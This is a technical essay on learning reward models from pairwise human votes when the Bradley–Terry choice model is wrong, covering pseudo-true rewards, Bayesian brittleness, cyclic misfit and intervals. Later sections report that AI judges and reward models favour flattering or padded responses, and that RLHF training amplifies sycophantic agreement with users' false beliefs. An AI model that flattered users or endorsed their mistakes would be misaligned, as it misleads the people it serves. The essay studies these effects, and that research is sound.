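Heavy tails help most when the misfit is large. In an example from Xing, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and people pay much more attention when comparing B with C than when comparing the other two pairs. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but the least-squares rewards are (1.07, 1.33, 0), which puts B above A. J is 1.33, eleven times as large as before. A thin-tailed learner becomes certain of the wrong order as c shrinks. With the t prior,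 the limiting interval for the gap between A and B is −0.27 ± 1.31, and the learner still gives A a 30% chance of being better than B.

Statisticians have already built comparison models with an explicit prior on part of the error. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) adds a cyclic term to the Bradley–Terry log-odds and gives it a shrinkage prior, so the extent to which the comparisons depart from a single ranking is estimated from the data. In simulations, the model recovered the cyclic and non-cyclic parts accurately, and its intervals had close to the intended coverage. Okahara and colleagues applied it to dominance contests between animals, where the aim is to describe who beats whom. In reward learning, the cyclic term would account for only part of the error, because a bias toward long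 answers has no cyclic part and would be included in the estimated scores.

### What the pseudo-true reward is good for

Andrews and colleagues conclude that pseudo-true values are "relevant for decision-making only in special cases", mainly because small changes to the error prior destroy the concentration. They add that expecting negligible error seems unreasonable in many economic applications. That expectation is at least as hard to justify for models of human choice, because people's attention lapses, the data pool people with different tastes, and people favour longer responses. The concentration theorem is therefore a weak defence of the pseudo-true reward.

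The pseudo-true reward is easier to defend as a best estimate than as a certainty. In the first three-response example, with equal weights, the learner's best estimate of the gap between A and B was 0.8 under every error prior centred on zero, however unsure the learner was. With a flat prior over rewards and a rotation-invariant error prior, the posterior is symmetric around the pseudo-true reward, so the pseudo-true reward is also the posterior mean whenever that mean exists. Andrews and colleagues note one case of this, a normal error prior, under which the pseudo-true value minimises expected squared error for every c.

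This matters for RLHF because its objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior leaves only the mean reward. A learner with large but symmetric uncertainty about its model's error would train the same chatbot as a dogmatic one. The uncertainty would change decisions with lopsided stakes, such as the choice between A and B when a mistake loses ten times as much as a success gains.

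The defence depends on two symmetric assumptions, a flat prior over rewards and an error prior with mean zero. Suppose the learner's priors for the three rewards are independent standard normal distributions instead of flat. With an error variance of 1, its estimate of the gap between A and B is 0.6. As the variance goes to zero, the estimate returns to 0.8. So the prior over rewards continues to influence the estimate as long as the error variance is above zero. The assumption that the error has mean zero is harder to defend for human feedback, because developers often know the error's likely direction. If they expect annotators to overrate long answers, an error prior with mean zero does not describe their beliefs, and the pseudo-true reward is not their best estimate.

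Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, defend pseudo-true values on different grounds. When a model is wrong, different estimators converge to different quantities, so a researcher should choose the estimator whose quantity comes closest to answering the research question. For example, a straight-line regression on a randomly assigned treatment recovers a weighted average of the treatment's real effects, even if the true relationship is curved. The nearest parallel for rewards is the Borda result, under whose conditions a Bradley–Terry learner ranks responses by their average win rate whether or not the model is true. Average win rate is a clear quantity, and it may be the one people want for a public leaderboard.

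Many economists already work this way. Of 22 recent papers in the *American Economic Review* that fitted models with more equations than unknowns, 14 reported no results with the weights that would give the most precise estimates if the model were true. Some authors chose weights to match the features of the data they cared about most. A developer could do the same with comparisons, but this freedom can be abused. In the three-response example, changing the weights on the pairs can put the fitted gap between A and B anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0. If J were zero, the weights would make no difference. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio prove that when a model's error is about as large as the sampling noise, the range of estimates a researcher can reach at a given standard error is proportional to √J.

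Kaido, in *Discussion*, adds that the pseudo-true value remains well defined even when no parameter value satisfies all of the model's equations. But comparing it with the quantity of interest only makes sense if that quantity has a true value outside the model. In the logit example in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, the unknowns are the real log-odds of a "yes" under two conditions not yet observed, and these exist whichever model is used. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio warn that preference parameters tied to a particular formula may have no meaning outside it. This problem partly applies to rewards. Whether A serves a person better than B can have an answer without Bradley–Terry, but "better by 0.8" uses a unit that depends on the noise in people's choices. If annotators became more careful, their log-odds would grow even if their values stayed the same.

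A developer can set the unit by defining the reward through the choices people would make with full information and plenty of time, much as Xing does. The error η is then the difference between those choices and the hurried ones in the dataset, and the developer could measure it on a sample of pairs. Without such measurements, a developer could at least follow Andrews, Chen and Tecchio's advice to report J alongside the estimate. Andrews and colleagues go further and use J to build an interval around the pseudo-true value that has the right coverage on average under every rotation-invariant error prior.

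## How slightly different priors keep two learners apart

Two learners can see the same unlimited votes, agree exactly on how people will vote next, and still disagree about which response is better. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this can happen even if both are almost sure what the votes mean. Economists had usually relied on a theorem by Leonard Savage, which says that Bayesians end up with the same beliefs if they know how likely each signal is in each state of the world and rule out no state.

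### The same votes, read in two ways

Suppose the unknown state is which of two responses, A or B, is better, and each signal is one vote. Savage's theorem covers a learner that knows what share of the votes the better response will get, say 70%. Acemoglu and colleagues' learner is unsure of this share. Its belief about A's long-run share of the votes has density f_A if A is better and f_B if B is better.

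After n votes, k of them for A, the likelihood of "A is better" is the average of s^k · (1 − s)^(n−k) over all shares s, weighted by f_A. As n grows, this expression becomes a narrow spike at the observed share, so only the densities at that share matter:

posterior odds that A is better = prior odds × f_A(s) / f_B(s)

Once the share is known, more votes change nothing, and the prior odds never drop out.

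In a constructed example, people choose chatbot response A over response B 60% of the time. Learner 1 treats this share as four times as likely if A is better than if B is better. Learner 2 takes into account that A is much longer. It expects a long response to win about 60% of votes even when it is worse, and far more when it is better, so it treats the 60% share as four times as likely if B is better. Both learners start with even odds on which response is better, but learner 1 ends up 80% sure that it is A and learner 2 only 20% sure. Both give A a 60% chance of winning the next vote. Their disagreement doesn't affect vote forecasts, but it matters to a developer who wants to train a chatbot to give better responses.

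A learner may instead be certain of the 70% figure, just as the ordinary reward learner is certain of Bradley–Terry. Liang's lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describe an extreme case in which every vote so far has gone to A. This learner becomes ever more certain both that A is better and that A will get 70% of future votes.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that extra votes for A can reasonably count against A. They give the example of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there help a candidate for promotion, but 2,000 would make the president doubt the description of the journal. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove a weaker result, that disagreement can survive even if extra votes for A never lower the probability that A is better.

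### Almost certain learners

Disagreement can persist even as both learners become surer of what votes mean. In a constructed version of Acemoglu and colleagues' main example, learner 1 is 99.9% sure that the better response will win between 69.5% and 70.5% of votes. Learner 2 is 99.9% sure that it will win between 71.5% and 72.5%. Each spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over all possible shares. Before any votes, learner 1 gives response A a two-thirds chance of being better, and learner 2 gives it one-third. A then wins 70% of the votes.

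| Votes | Learner 1: probability that A is better | Learner 2: probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 20,000 | above 0.999 | 0.36 |
| unlimited | above 0.999 | 0.33 |

With 1,000 votes, learner 2 cannot reliably distinguish a share of 70% from one of 72%, and either share suggests that A is better. With 20,000 votes, it can tell that the share lies outside the range it expected. It then has to explain the votes with the 0.1% of its prior probability that it had spread evenly. That part makes a 70% share equally likely whichever response is better, so learner 2's belief about which is better returns to its prior.

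Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this middle period of agreement can be arbitrarily long if the learners' uncertainty is small enough. But in one of their examples, the learners know the probabilities to about three digits, and their expected disagreement still starts to grow rapidly after only about 30 observations.

Each learner in the table is 99.9% sure that it will find out which response is better and that the other will not. That expectation alone can change behaviour. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a buyer who thinks an asset has a two-thirds chance of paying 1, while its owner thinks the chance is one-third. If both were certain what future news would mean, the buyer would pay one-third at once and expect to gain one-third. With slight uncertainty of the kind in the table, the buyer expects to learn from the news whether the asset will pay, while the owner's price stays the same.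 Waiting is then worth 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 to the buyer, which is more than the one-third from buying at once, so they don't trade at first.

The general theorem shows that for any two learners who are certain what signals mean, some vanishingly small uncertainty keeps them apart, even if they expect the same shares, but not that every small uncertainty does. The learners in the table are also close only in the shares they expect, which differ by two percentage points. Their ranges do not overlap, so they give very different probabilities to a share of 72%.

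### Which tails allow disagreement

Acemoglu and colleagues exclude abrupt cases like the one in the table by requiring *uniform convergence*. As the uncertainty shrinks, each learner's density ratio must approach its limit at a common pace for all shares close to the expected ones. Under this condition, the learners still come to agree if and only if each would also become certain of the right state after seeing the share the other expects.

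In the leading case, the better response's share equals the share a learner expects plus noise that shrinks towards zero. Disagreement persists if the tails of the noise fall polynomially, as in a t distribution, but vanishes if they fall exponentially or faster, as in a normal distribution.

Suppose learner 1 expects the better response to win 55% of votes and learner 2 expects it to win 65%. Response A then wins 55% of votes against response B. That is 10 points from the share learner 2 expects if A is better and 20 points from the share it expects if B is better. The table shows each learner's probability that A is better, starting from even priors. The heavy-tailed noise has a t distribution with one degree of freedom, whose density falls as the inverse square of the distance when the distance is large.

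| Scale of the noise | Learner 1, heavy tails | Learner 2, heavy tails | Learner 1, normal | Learner 2, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 5 points | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 2 points | 0.96 | 0.80 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 1 point | 0.99 | 0.80 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

With heavy tails, an error of 20 points is always at least a quarter as likely as one of 10 points, so learner 2 stays at 80%. The probability of the larger error becomes negligible by comparison if the noise is normal.

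The lasting disagreement can be small. If the learners expected 70% and 75% instead, and A won 70% of the time, learner 2's two distances would be 5 and 45 points, and it would end up 98.8% sure. Heavy tails matter most when people choose the better response only slightly more often than the worse one.

Andrews and colleagues impose almost the same tail condition on error priors. As errors grow, an error larger by a fixed factor must become negligibly likely compared with the smaller one.

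Thin tails have different effects in the two theorems. In Andrews and colleagues' setting, they make a single learner certain of the pseudo-true reward, and heavy tails prevent this only if the misfit J is positive. Acemoglu and colleagues' learners can disagree without any misfit, because the same share of votes fits either state when the meaning of votes is uncertain. Their thin-tail result applies to a choice among a few states, each with its own expected share of votes.

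Two learners whose error priors have thin tails can still disagree about a reward that can take any value. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B are 0.2. One learner expects no bias, and the other expects A's length to add 0.3 to the log-odds. If both have normal error priors and the variances shrink towards zero, the first becomes certain that A is better by 0.2 and the second that B is better by 0.1. They disagree because their error priors have different means, which Andrews and colleagues rule out by assuming a mean of zero.

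### Bayesian brittleness

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) study how far a posterior could move if the learner's prior or model were replaced with the worst one nearby. They measure closeness mainly by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When continuous data are measured finely enough, the posterior estimate can move to either end of the range the original model allows. They call this *brittleness*.

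In the example, a learner estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation very close to 0.5. The original model has a parameter θ with a uniform prior. The distribution is concentrated near 0 when θ is near 0 and near 1 when θ is near 1. By symmetry, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5.

The altered model differs from the original only in a tiny interval around 0.5, where it multiplies the density by one-billionth whenever θ is below 0.999. Because the interval is so narrow, the two models are almost identical in total variation. But 99.9% of the prior now lies on distributions that make the observation practically impossible. The distributions holding the other 0.1% fit it far better, though still poorly, so they receive nearly all the posterior. The estimate jumps from 0.5 to almost 1. A similar alteration that left only values of θ near 0 unchanged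 would move it to almost 0.

One objection is that nobody would choose the altered model without having seen the data. Owhadi and colleagues respond that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. The average case is milder. If two learners' joint distributions over states and data differ by ε in total variation, and the data come from either distribution, their posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average. When ε is small, each learner should therefore expect brittleness to be rare. This is less reassuring when the model is wrong, because data that the learner considers rare may then be common.

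Another objection is that the altered model gives the actual observation an implausibly low probability. Owhadi and colleagues therefore consider only distributions that give the data a probability within a factor of α of some reference value. In their example, the largest possible estimate of a certain probability is 0.5 before the data. Afterwards it rises to 0.8 if α is 2 and to 0.99 if α is 10. If α is 1, the estimate is stable, but the data have no effect on it. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. If the factor applies to each observation separately, small tolerances accumulate, so a factor of 1.1 allows an estimate of 0.98 after 20 observations.

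Other ways of measuring closeness give more reassuring results. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2020) proved that small changes in the prior or the log-likelihood cause at most proportional changes in the posterior. Versions of the result hold for total variation, Hellinger and Wasserstein distances and KL divergence. The result is consistent with the brittleness theorem because dividing a likelihood by a billion changes its logarithm by 20.7, which Sprungk's analysis counts as a large change even if it affects only a tiny interval. Sprungk also found that sensitivity grows as the posterior becomes more concentrated.

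In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) raise two problems with relying on KL divergence. We cannot verify from discrete data that a model is close to reality in KL divergence, and earlier work on small perturbations found that sensitivity grows without limit as data accumulate.

### Can yes-or-no votes produce brittleness?

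The brittleness theorem requires the probability of every observation to approach zero as measurement becomes finer. A vote between two responses doesn't meet this condition, because one of the two always has a probability of at least one half. Owhadi and colleagues describe Bayesian methods as robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

For a fixed choice model, one can calculate how robust. If the prior changes by ε in total variation, no posterior probability changes by more than

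ε × (highest likelihood under any reward) / (average likelihood under the prior)

Suppose 70% of votes go to A, and the prior treats all choice probabilities as equally likely. Changing the prior by 0.001 can then move a posterior probability by at most 0.3 percentage points after 10 votes, 0.9 points after 100 and 9 points after 10,000. This limit grows with the square root of the number of votes, and after about 1.3 million votes it is too large to rule out any change. By then, the share of votes for A is measured very finely, much like the continuous data in the brittleness theorem.

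This protection depends on treating votes as independent. Suppose 14 of 20 votes go to A, and the learner considers two rewards, one predicting that A wins 70% of votes and the other 30%. Starting from even priors, it becomes 99.9% sure of the reward that favours A. Under this reward, the exact sequence of 20 votes has a probability of five in a million. Making that sequence a billion times less likely under this reward barely changes the model in total variation, but it makes the learner almost certain of the other reward. If the model may depend only on the number of votes for A and not on their order, the same change has to remove a probability of 19%, which is no longer small. Votes from one annotator do depend on each other, but nobody has a reason to single out one exact sequence.

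A more realistic danger arises when the choice model is wrong. In a final constructed example, two learners split almost all their prior probability equally between the candid and soothing rewards from the first worked example, which predict that people choose A over B 73% and 27% of the time, respectively. People actually choose A 60% of the time. Each learner also gives one-millionth of its prior to an explanation that predicts exactly 60%. Learner 1's explanation is that A is slightly better, while learner 2's is that B is better but people choose A for its length.

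The reserved explanation gains 0.04 in log-odds per vote over the candid reward, so the two are equally probable after about 330 votes. After 1,000 votes, the expected odds in favour of the reserved explanation are hundreds of billions to one. Learner 1 is then almost certain that A is better, while learner 2 is almost certain that B is better. Their priors differ by one-millionth in total variation, and they make the same predictions about future votes.

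Unlike the altered models in the brittleness theorem, these explanations do not have to match the exact data. An explanation that predicted 62% would gain almost as much per vote. Owhadi and colleagues describe the same mechanism: they move a tiny share of a wrong prior onto the distribution that generates the data, and the whole posterior then concentrates there. A small doubt in a contaminated error prior comes to dominate the posterior in the same way. Two learners with nearly identical priors can therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions from finitely many yes-or-no votes, provided that no reward to which they give substantial prior probability fits the votes well and there are enough votes to reveal the poor fit.

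## Which errors in the choice model the data can reveal

People's votes can reveal an error in the choice model only if no reward could have produced the same votes under that model. In pairwise comparisons, such an error appears as log-odds that don't sum to zero around a cycle, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. A bias that adds a fixed amount to each response's score can't be detected, because a reward that included that amount would produce the same votes. A preference for long or flattering answers is mostly a bias of this type.

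### Splitting the error

In the earlier three-response example with log-odds of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, suppose the true reward gaps are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.1. The differences between the log-odds and these gaps are the choice model's errors, and they split into two parts.

| Pair | Log-odds | True gap | Error | Detectable part | Undetectable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
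| B over C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A over C | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The *detectable error* is the part of the choice model's error that no reward can reproduce. It is the misses of 0.2 that remain after the least-squares fit, and their squares add up to the misfit J of 0.12. The rest, the *undetectable error*, has the same effect on the votes as an extra 0.5 of reward for A, so it raises the fitted gap between A and B from 0.3 to 0.8 without adding to J.

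The same split works for any number of responses. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores as the scores whose differences are closest to the observed log-odds, without assuming that the model is true. Any error that is itself a set of score differences becomes part of the scores. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) shows that if people compare all pairs of n responses, the cyclic remainder has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions. That is the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, minus the n − 1 rewards that are free to vary. Each dimension is one check on the model, so two responses give no checks, three give one and ten give 36.

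If people compare only some of the pairs, there are fewer checks on the choice model. Singh and Davidov prove that the misfit is always zero if the comparisons form a tree, meaning that exactly one chain of comparisons links any two responses. In the extreme case of two responses per prompt, there is no check within any prompt, even with a million votes. The only checks then come from limits on the reward model, such as having to score every response with the same weights.

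Most errors are only partly detectable from the data. The table gives the detectable share of the squared error for four constructed cases, with all pairs weighted equally. Three of the cases use numbers from earlier examples.

| Cause of the error | True gaps (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Log-odds | Detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is long, which adds 1 to its score | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 0% |
| 20% of choices are random | 2, 2, 4 | 1.42, 1.42, 2.05 | 5% |
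| Half the annotators have no preference | 1, 1, 2 on average | 0.80, 0.80, 1.05 | 10% |
| People attend mainly to B against C | 1, 1, 2 | 0.4, 2.0, 0.4 | 34% |

Random choices do create a misfit, but most of their effect looks like a set of smaller rewards.

### An interval built from the misfit

Andrews and colleagues use J to build an interval for the true value of any quantity in the model. For the gap between A and B, it is

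fitted gap ± √(J / (k − p)) · σ · t

k is the number of log-odds and p is the number of unknown rewards, so k − p is the number of checks. The square root estimates the size of a typical error from the misfit per check, and σ converts an error of that size into an error in the fitted gap. σ depends on the weights and on which pairs people compared. It equals √(2/n) when they compare all pairs of n responses and the weights are equal. The last factor, t, is the critical value of Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. It is large when there are few checks, because they give only a rough estimate of how large the errors are.

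With log-odds of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, the 95% interval is 0.8 ± √0.12 × 0.82 × 12.7, or 0.8 ± 3.6. It runs from −2.8 to 4.4, so either response could be better. More responses make the interval much narrower. In the table, the fitted gap stays at 0.8 and the misfit per check at 0.12.

| Responses | Checks | σ | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 12.7 | 0.8 ± 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.71 | 3.18 | 0.8 ± 0.78 |
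| 5 | 6 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 0.8 ± 0.54 |
| 10 | 36 | 0.45 | 2.03 | 0.8 ± 0.31 |
| 20 | 171 | 0.32 | 1.97 | 0.8 ± 0.22 |

By Proposition 5, the interval has 95% coverage on average under every error prior that is rotation-invariant and meets the earlier smoothness and mean-zero conditions. Before seeing any votes, a learner with such a prior assigns 95% probability to the interval containing the true gap. The result requires no limit on the size of the error, because doubling every error doubles both the width of the interval and the distance between the fitted and true gaps. Only the direction of the error affects whether the interval contains the true gap, and rotation invariance makes all directions equally likely.

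The guarantee does not apply once the learner has seen the votes. A learner who was already nearly certain of a gap of 5 would still be nearly certain that an interval of 0.8 ± 0.31 had missed the true gap. Andrews and colleagues note that only an interval covering every possible value could guarantee some coverage after seeing the data for all the priors they allow. They also show that the same formula works with a finite sample if model error and sampling noise together are rotation-invariant.

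### Bounding the total error instead

A developer could instead assume a limit on the total squared error, d², and keep every reward that respects it. The range for the gap is then

fitted gap ± σ · √(d² − J)

The range shrinks as the misfit grows, because the misfit counts towards the allowed error and leaves less room for undetectable error. Andrews and colleagues find this counter-intuitive. The table compares the two methods for ten responses, with a limit of d² = 6, equivalent to a typical error of 0.37 per pair.

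| Misfit J | Range under the limit | 95% interval from the misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 ± 1.10 | 0.8 ± 0 |
| 1.08 | 0.8 ± 0.99 | 0.8 ± 0.16 |
| 4.32 | 0.8 ± 0.58 | 0.8 ± 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.8 ± 0 | 0.8 ± 0.37 |
| Above 6 | No reward qualifies | Wider still |

The shrinking range is correct if the limit is known. But the limit is usually a guess, and a misfit close to that guess is a reason to raise it, since the votes give only a lower bound on the error. The limit does better in the top row, however, where the votes fit perfectly, because the range under the limit is then at its widest, while the interval from the misfit is a single point.

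### Length and flattery as false rewards

That single point can be the wrong reward. In the earlier length example, where every extra hundred words adds 0.5 to the log-odds, J is zero and the interval shrinks to a reward that increases with useless words. Flattery has the same effect if it adds a fixed amount to a response's appeal. Cyclic error from other causes would widen the interval, but not necessarily enough to include the true reward gap. Suppose the interval is 0.8 ± 0.31 and A is 200 words longer than B. The true gap is then −0.2, well outside the interval, and B is the better response.

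Proposition 5 excludes this case by assuming rotation invariance, under which biases of this sort are no more likely than cyclic errors of the same size. This assumption is stronger than it looks. It implies that the expected detectable share of the squared error for n responses is the number of checks divided by the number of pairs, or (n − 2)/n, which is a third for three responses, 80% for ten and 98% for a hundred. A developer who relies on the interval for a hundred responses therefore expects nearly all of the choice model's error to show up as cycles.

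In a constructed test, each pair of responses has its own independent error and each response has a fixed bonus, with the same standard deviation for both. The 95% interval contains the true gap between two responses only 46% of the time with ten responses and 15% of the time with a hundred. Coverage falls because adding responses averages out the independent errors but not the bonuses.

The weights express a belief about which errors are likely, so a developer can partly correct this by choosing weights that allow for fixed bonuses. In the same test, these weights widen the ten-response interval from 0.8 ± 0.31 to 0.8 ± 1.04 and restore the 95% coverage. But the developer must supply the relative size of the bonuses, because J contains no information about it, and the interval still shrinks to a point when J is zero.

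Economists face a version of this problem. In one of Andrews and colleagues' examples, they estimate the average effect of a treatment using several *instruments*, which are sources of random variation in who gets treated. Each instrument gives its own estimate, and J measures how much the estimates differ. They can differ because the treatment's effect varies from person to person and each instrument changes who gets treated in a different group. If all the instruments happened to affect the same sort of person, the estimates would all give the same wrong average and J would be zero.

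Rotation invariance is a reasonable starting assumption when the instruments have little in common, such as a lottery and a change in the law, because there is no reason to expect their errors to align. It is hard to defend for ordinary preference data, where a response's length affects every comparison in which it appears and can align the errors. It is more plausible if the responses have similar length, tone and format.

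### How large the visible and hidden errors are

Measured cyclic misses are mostly small. Xing analysed a Chatbot Arena sample with 74 pairs of 32 chatbots, which allow 43 checks. The typical miss was a little under 0.1 in log-odds. A rough calculation with equal weights gives an interval of about ±0.17 for an average compared pair, before accounting for sampling noise.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained reward models that add a cyclic term to the usual difference in scores. This raised a small Gemma model's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23 percentage points. The modest gain is consistent with preferences having a small cyclic part, although the benchmark may contain few cycles.

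AI judges, which developers often use in place of annotators, vary more. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, judges produced cycles among three answers at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on material from the question-and-answer site Quora. Some of the cycles came from models that tended to pick the option in a particular position. Without the most extreme of these models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora material and −0.25 on a set of work tasks. The latter is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

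More consistent judges would produce a smaller J and a narrower interval, whether or not they were less biased. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two other AI evaluators on pairs of responses that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. The evaluators chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

People also have stylistic preferences. In 2,500 examples from a widely used training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time (0.64 in log-odds). For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4% (0.18). The formatting effect is nearly four times the ±0.17 from the Chatbot Arena calculation, so an interval of that width could easily miss a bias of this size. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, and responses with lists may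 also have been better in other ways.

Bharadwaj and colleagues removed most of that confounding by exaggerating a single feature in each pair. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. Reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The models also preferred the padded version in 60.1% of pairs. Redundant phrases are hard to defend as something people value, but lists can make an answer easier to read. People would vote the same way whether they valued the lists or were swayed by them, so the votes can't distinguish the two.

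Even a modest false reward can have a large effect once a developer trains a chatbot on it. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training makes a chatbot agree more with false beliefs exactly when, among its original responses, agreement is positively correlated with an exponential function of the learned reward. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the learned reward is 1 point higher for responses that agree but doesn't otherwise distinguish between responses. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.5, the best policy under that reward multiplies the odds of agreement by e² ≈ 7.4 and agrees 76% of the time.

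The learned reward can be right even when choices form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's cyclic choices can come from a mixture of coherent orderings. The same can happen with people. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. J is 1.44, twelve times as large as in the first example, and the interval for the gap between A and B is 0 ± 12. But if everyone values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, all three responses have the same average value, so the fitted reward, which rates them equally, is exactly right.

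Researchers usually start from the hypothesis that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset can seem to support transitivity only because it has too little evidence to reject it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts from the hypothesis that transitivity fails, so the data must provide evidence for transitivity. The test checks only whether most people prefer A to C when most prefer A to B and most prefer B to C.

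Bradley–Terry requires much more than a consistent ranking. With log-odds of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, and observed shares that match them, Toyoda's test would confirm the ordering at the 5% level after about 11 votes per pair, but an ordinary test would need about 180 votes per pair to reject Bradley–Terry. A dataset can therefore give good evidence of a consistent ranking long before it can show that Bradley–Terry gets the sizes of the gaps wrong.

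### Why simplicity does not separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot identify a person's biases by looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation. The paper describes a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and so includes all of the person's biases. Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

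They then add a preference for simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Three degenerate explanations turn out to be almost as short as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing and simply follows a fixed rule.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person values the opposite of what they do, and always picks the worst action.

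Each of these explanations needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines. No other explanation can be much shorter, because it must also generate the behaviour. If we flip the sign of a reasonable reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given, the behaviour also stays the same and the explanation is almost the same length. For example, when people compare two responses, someone who values candour and picks the response they prefer makes the same choices as someone who values flattery and reliably picks the response they like less.

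Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, which cultures and individuals disagree about.

This step is the weakest, because showing that human biases are complicated does not show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If behaviour comes from something like a reward and an imperfect planner, that pair might be the shortest program, and the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer. The argument might also imply that simplicity fails in physics, since a theory whose initial conditions list everything that ever happens, and whose laws do nothing, fits every observation. Yet physicists use simplicity successfully.

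The comparison with physics is limited, though, because a learner can predict behaviour without separating reward from planner but needs the right separation to act on the person's behalf. The reply also gives only limited help against the flipped reward. If reversing both the reward and the planner added ten bits to the program, a prior that halves with every extra bit would favour the original by about 1,000 to 1. That ratio would depend on the programming language, and observing more behaviour would not change it.

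For length bias, preferring the simpler explanation may even favor the wrong reward, because a reward that values length can explain the votes by itself, while one that ignores length can explain them only with a separate bias toward longer answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that no observation of behaviour can supply these *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of them.

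One such assumption is that extra words have no value in themselves, which a developer can build in by not letting the reward depend on length. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and differ only in that A is longer, which adds 0.5 to its log-odds against each of the others. If each response has a free score, J is zero. If the reward cannot use length, it must score all three equally, and J rises to 0.5. The data now reveal the bias, but only because the developer decided beforehand that it was a bias. If people preferred the longer answer because it was more thorough, the votes and J would be the same.

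## How reward error depends on the size of the modelling error

A nearly correct choice model may or may not give a nearly correct reward, depending largely on what the learner already knows about the reward and on how hard someone later optimises it. This matters to developers because votes can't reveal every error in the choice model.

### When a small modelling error gives a small reward error

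*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for demonstrations. The learner fits the reward parameters to a person's actions by maximum likelihood. The paper measures modelling error as the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, and reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

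Hong and colleagues prove that a small modelling error can cause a large reward error. For any assumed model and any dataset of continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and under every reward, but whose actions lead the learner to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter near 0 makes low numbers better. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that when the parameter is almost 0 they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around one high number. A learner that observes this number infers a parameter near 1. The construction resembles those behind Bayesian brittleness. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice because it has to single out the exact actions in the dataset.

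Their positive result assumes that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. This means that the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

(reward error)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

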